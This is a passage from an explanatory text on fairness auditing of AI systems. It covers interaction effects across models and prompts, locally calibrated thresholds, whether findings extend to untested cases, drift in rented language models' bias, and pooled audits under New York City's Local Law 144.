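Model A's average gap is 4 points above the overall average of 4, and prompt 1's is 2 points above it. Without an interaction, model A would have a gap of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points with prompt 1. The actual gap is 14, so the interaction is 4 points. Squaring each kind of effect and adding up the squares over all nine cells gives 96 for models, 24 for prompts and 96 for interactions. Differences between models therefore account for 44% of the variation, differences between prompts for 11%, and interactions for 44%.

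An employer who looked only at the averages would switch from model A to model C. The switch would not change the gap under prompt 2, and under prompt 3 it would replace a gap that favours men with an equally large one that favours women. If the interaction share were close to zero, the differences between the models would be about the same under all three prompts.

Some of an interaction may be sampling error. If each of the nine gaps had a standard error of 3 points, sampling error would contribute about 36 of the 96. The auditor should therefore repeat the measurements. The shares also describe only how the gaps differ. If all nine gaps were 4 points, there would be no variation to divide, even though every model would favour men under every prompt.

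Simson and colleagues used a similar method to find which choices in building a model affected its fairness score. The cut-off alone accounted for 8% of the variation, and how they split the data for training and testing accounted for 38%. The combination of the two accounted for another 31%. Flagging only a tenth of people produced the least fair models with one way of splitting the data, but the fairest on average with the others. Someone who varied one choice at a time could easily have missed this.

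A crossed design gives results only for the settings it includes. Reynolds points out that if one study varies the prompt and another varies the job, neither shows whether the effect of the prompt depends on the job. An auditor who wants to combine the two results needs a study that varies both.

### Thresholds from another population

Many audits compare a disparity with a fixed threshold, but even a fair system will show some disparity by chance. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) examined how widely a threshold applies. They simulated cities of 800 residents so that they knew which decision systems were fair. Their measure compares people who have similar qualifications but live in different areas. It rises when the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse decision.

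Outcomes in a real city can cluster for harmless reasons, such as a local job market. If a cluster of bad outcomes happens to overlap with the places where a protected group lives, a fair system will have a high score. The researchers first set a threshold that only 5% of fair cities without such clusters exceeded, then applied it to cities with clusters. For comparison, they calculated a separate threshold for each city by fitting a model of fair decisions to its data and simulating 499 sets of outcomes.

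| | Borrowed threshold | City's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fair systems flagged, areas' make-up known | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair systems flagged, make-up estimated | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair systems flagged, make-up known | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Unfair systems flagged, make-up estimated | 27.4% | 22.4% |

"Known" means that the auditor had the true group make-up of each area and people's true qualifications, which no real auditor has. Using each city's own threshold reduced detection by only 5 points with estimates and by 25 points with the true values, although a threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of fair systems will also catch more unfair ones.

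Larger audits helped only a little. The borrowed threshold flagged 25% of fair systems in cities of 400 people and 18% in cities of 1,600. More data makes the measurement of each city more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between cities.

A city's own threshold depends on how much geographical variation a fair system may show, which is a judgement that can't be determined from the data. In one set of simulations, allowing finer geographical patterns reduced the share of unfair systems detected from 47% to 15%. Jafta and colleagues therefore want regulators to make this judgement before anyone looks at the outcomes. Their realistic audit detected only about one in five unfair systems, so passing it would be weak evidence that a system is fair. These figures apply to one measure in simulated cities and don't show how often a simple rule such as the four-fifths threshold gives the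 wrong answer.

### From tested to untested cases

Suppose the vendor of the dropout software wants to claim that an audit at one college also applies to others. Reynolds uses Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether such an extension is justified. Projectibility concerns a specific inference from the audit's results to other cases, so nobody can judge whether an audit "generalises" without knowing which cases are meant.

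According to Reynolds, support for extending a finding to new cases commonly comes from four sources. The auditor can test some of the new cases directly, or vary a feature that might change the result. Background knowledge can explain why some differences matter and others don't. Someone can also repeat the study with another developer's model, in a later year, or with some other substantial change.

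Reynolds illustrates the procedure with an imaginary law firm that wants AI to draft research memos for lawyers to review. Before testing, the firm decides what it will accept. It must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos have a serious defect, and no memo may contain a citation that leads nowhere. It then checks 200 memos for each kind of use:

| Proposed use | Serious defects | Verdict |
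|---|---|---|
| Questions about termination clauses | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Questions about notice periods | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| A later version of the software | Not tested | Unresolved |

With 2 defects in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as 3.11%, just over the firm's limit, so the second use needs more data. Success with termination clauses does not justify the use for notice periods. A fairness auditor could make the same kind of list for next year's students, a college where few students work long hours, and the next version of the software.

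A second college could also audit the system on its own students. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local evidence makes the vendor's extension unnecessary without confirming it. The second college would have its answer, but a third could not rely on the two results unless someone had shown why they should apply there.

Audit results are more useful to others when they are broken down, because an overall figure can hide large differences. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions and made 32 comparisons of models' scores before and after. The average score typically moved by less than 1 point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly 7, because rises and falls cancelled out. Similarly, a call centre that knew only the overall 15-point gap between rural and urban callers couldn't work out what to expect from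 its own callers without the separate error rates for noisy and clear lines.

### When the provider changes the model

Companies often rent language models from a provider, which can change or withdraw them at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in an invented start-up, and how much. The founder's name and university varied while the pitch stayed the same. Facchini audited the models in September 2025, a year later, and again in October 2026. The clearest pattern was that models gave more money to founders from elite universities such as Harvard. The study tracks whether a measurement of this preference stays accurate. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, and education isn't a legally protected characteristic.

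Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route under its original name a year later. It received identical prompts, but its average premium for elite founders had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966. In a joint test of nine effects of names, sex and universities, the overall change was one that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). No single effect had clearly changed once Facchini allowed for the number of tests and the use of only 36 names. Five weeks later the elite premium was almost the same as in the second audit, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the drop.

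The provider may have changed how it ran the model, such as its safety filters or default settings, or put a different model behind the same name. An auditor can't tell from the answers alone which of these happened. Facchini also didn't record which version produced the answers in 2025, so the comparison relies on the name in the original program.

A result can become outdated within weeks. The premium from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. The study repeated the measurement at a later date only once per model, so it can't show how common changes of this size are.

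Newer models also favoured elite founders, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more than the other founders it funded. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but the difference in investment size fell to €9,403. An auditor who rechecked only investment size would have reported a big improvement and missed the wider gap in how often founders were funded.

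All 16 runs, with models from five providers, showed a premium for elite founders. Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to the whole class of models and persists, while evidence about any one model goes out of date. The results fit this theory, but Facchini developed it after seeing the data from the first two audits. The results also cover only one kind of decision, and a smaller or less widely shared disparity might be less persistent.

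Providers gave anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of changes. Facchini therefore recommends auditing again whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and recording which version produced each response.

### What New York's law assumes

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a fixed interval for audits. As Jafta and colleagues summarise the law, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and the employer has given the required notices.

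The city's 2023 rules also normally require auditors to use historical data, meaning records of employers' actual use of the tool. Auditors may pool records from several employers, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must include the reason and the source of the data.

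For a new customer, the law therefore treats the result as something that comes with the tool. For an existing customer, it treats the employer's own applicants as relevant, but pooling can hide them. Suppose two employers contribute these records:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer Y | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
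| Both together | 390 of 1,000 | 410 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

Employer X can rely on the pooled ratio of 0.95 because it contributed its records, although its own ratio is 0.60. The pooled ratio is correct for the 2,000 applicants together, but it doesn't describe either employer and isn't a property of the tool alone.

The audit is renewed yearly because its results go out of date, but the schedule stays the same even when the model changes. An employer could rely for eleven months on an audit of a model that its provider replaced in the second month.

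### Rewriting an audit's conclusion

An auditor can prevent many mistaken extensions by putting the limits of a finding into the sentence that reports it. The auditor of the dropout software might be tempted to write:

"The software is biased against first-generation students."

With an invented year and version number, the same evidence supports this instead:

"We studied 1,100 students who entered this college in 2025 and were still enrolled a year later. Version 2.1 of the software had wrongly predicted dropout for 36% of those whose parents have no degree and 20% of the others (a gap of 16 points, 95% interval 11 to 21). The result was the same at every cut-off we tried from 0.2 to 0.6. We have not tested other colleges, other years or later versions."
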